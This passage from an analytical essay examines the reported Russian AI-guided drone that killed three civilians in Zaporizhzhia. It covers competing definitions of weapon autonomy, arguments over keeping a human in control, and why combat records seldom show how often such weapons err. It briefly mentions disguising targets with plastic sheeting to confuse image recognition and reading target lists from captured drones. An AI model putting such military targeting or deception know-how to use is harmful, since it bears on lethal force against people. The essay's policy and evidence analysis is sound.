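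The drone that killed the three people is also harder to assess than the others because the article doesn't show its wreckage. Times reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones, which had failed to explode. The case that the fatal drone was choosing its own target rests partly on its resemblance to those two and on its group's radio silence. Russia probably was testing self-targeting drones in Zaporizhzhia, but it is less certain that this one's software had selected a target before it crashed.

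Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering below. The immediate failure was in flying, not in recognising a target, so a test that scored only the recognition software would have missed it. Similarly, a reliability figure for Starship's detonators would have missed the rocket's slow break-up. Better flying would not have made the attack safe for civilians, because the drone would then have reached the propane tanks. People had already chosen the gas station as the target, and they are responsible for that choice whatever the software did afterwards.

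Anyone who can read the target list in a captured drone's unencrypted module knows what to disguise. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The drones that failed to explode had evidently neither destroyed themselves nor erased their software.

### How much autonomy anyone has fielded

In mid-2026, before the Zaporizhzhia report, Bondar and Mande wrote for CSIS that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning complete autonomy on board the drone. They thought Russia had come closest with the V2U. Later in the same paper, they warned that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", which contradicts the earlier statement if both are taken literally.

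The contradiction arises mostly from different definitions of autonomy. For Bondar and Mande, a truly autonomous drone is given a goal by a user and works out its own route, navigation, target and method of strike. By the Ukrainian account, the Zaporizhzhia drone did much less, because people had chosen the gas station and programmed the course. Under the American directive, a weapon only has to be able to select and engage targets without further intervention, so a drone that picks a tank at a gas station might well qualify. The directive's test should matter more to a certifier, because a drone can hit the wrong thing without having planned its own route.

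Bondar's comments on the Zaporizhzhia attack were cautious too. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports that she told The New York Times it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians, and that she called the Nvidia module the "best evidence" that Russia was experimenting with such systems. Rzeczpospolita specifies that the first claim depends on the findings holding up, while Tom's Hardware omits this condition and reports her as calling the attack the first such case. Defense Daily reported that she told a webinar on unmanned systems that drones able to work with little or no human intervention still fell short of their promise. These comments are consistent with both sides trying out a technology that neither can yet depend on.

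Ukraine's position on full autonomy is not entirely clear. Glavcom reports that the defence ministry forbids it in the final stage of a strike, although officials have discussed relaxing the rule with manufacturers. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in recent months against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Either the rule has an exception for tests, or the ministry interprets it loosely.

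The published accounts of these weapons contain no approval document, independent safety test or measured hit or error rate. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told The New York Times that the developers had trained the Russian software in virtual reality. Ukraine says the trials over Zaporizhzhia began in May, so the first realistic test of the complete system may have taken place over an inhabited city. Developers claim, without figures, that self-targeting drones can be more precise than a remote pilot.

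### If an opponent removes the human

British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The obvious objection in 2026 is that an adversary won't follow such a rule. If Russia's drones can attack under jamming and Britain's can't, British troops will suffer for it. Bondar and Mande similarly argue to an American audience that caution carries its own risk, because Russia is free of the ethical and regulatory limits that bind the West and learns from every engagement. They want the United States to start experimenting now, but in training and exercises, not in an inhabited city.

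The argument is strongest where there is no time for a human decision, as when dozens of drones attack a ship at once. It is much weaker for a gas station, because the attack can wait. People who make the argument also tend to assume that removing the human makes a weapon better. Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, disagrees. According to Glavcom, he thinks human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical. The Zaporizhzhia drone hit a wall, so it is hardly evidence against his view. The legal duty to spare civilians also still applies when the other side ignores it.

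A rule requiring human involvement needn't require a person to watch every attack until impact. Terminal guidance, for instance, can finish an attack after jamming begins. A weapon limited to this can't find new targets without a link, which will sometimes matter a great deal, but a person still decides who may be attacked, and has information when deciding. Defenders of human control should hold it to the same standard they apply to autonomous weapons, because the Patriot crew were in the loop and still approved the wrong target.

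Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, expects pressure to remove the human to come from commanders, who may start to treat it as a practical necessity long before anyone changes the rules. He doubts that adversaries would respect a total ban, and wants the United States to push instead for international standards on testing, evaluation and accountability. Such standards would help certifiers, who would still need someone to produce the data.

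### What combat records leave out

Combat is a good way to discover failures nobody thought to test for. For example, it took a war to show how readily the Patriot system could mistake an aircraft descending normally for a missile. A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something cannot happen.

Combat provides much less evidence of how often a weapon goes wrong. To work that out, someone would have to trace the drones that stopped transmitting and count the people and objects that each one passed. Reports of attacks contain almost none of this information. The Zaporizhzhia drone became known because three people died. If another drone had misidentified a shed in an empty field, probably nobody would have recorded it.

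Evidence about software and evidence about harm also tend to come from different drones. An explosion may destroy a drone's computer, so the readable computers tend to come from drones that failed to explode and harmed no one. In Zaporizhzhia, reporters photographed modules from drones that hadn't killed anyone, and those modules can't show what the fatal drone's camera captured.

Matching a witness's account to a machine's decision would require a log of the time, the position, the image and the label the software gave that image. A weapon that works without a link may not transmit such a log, which, as Mako notes, makes a violation harder to prove and easier to deny. The Tornado inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. It had this evidence because the two forces were allies and wanted the same answer, whereas Russia has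 no reason to give Ukrainian investigators its software records.

An army could still collect better evidence about its own weapons. It could count every launch, fit each weapon with a recorder that survives the explosion, and send a piloted drone to photograph where each one came down. But the recorder would add weight and the enemy might capture it, and the piloted drone would need a working link in the same jammed area. Units would also have to keep doing this during a war for weapons that missed, which they have little reason to look for.
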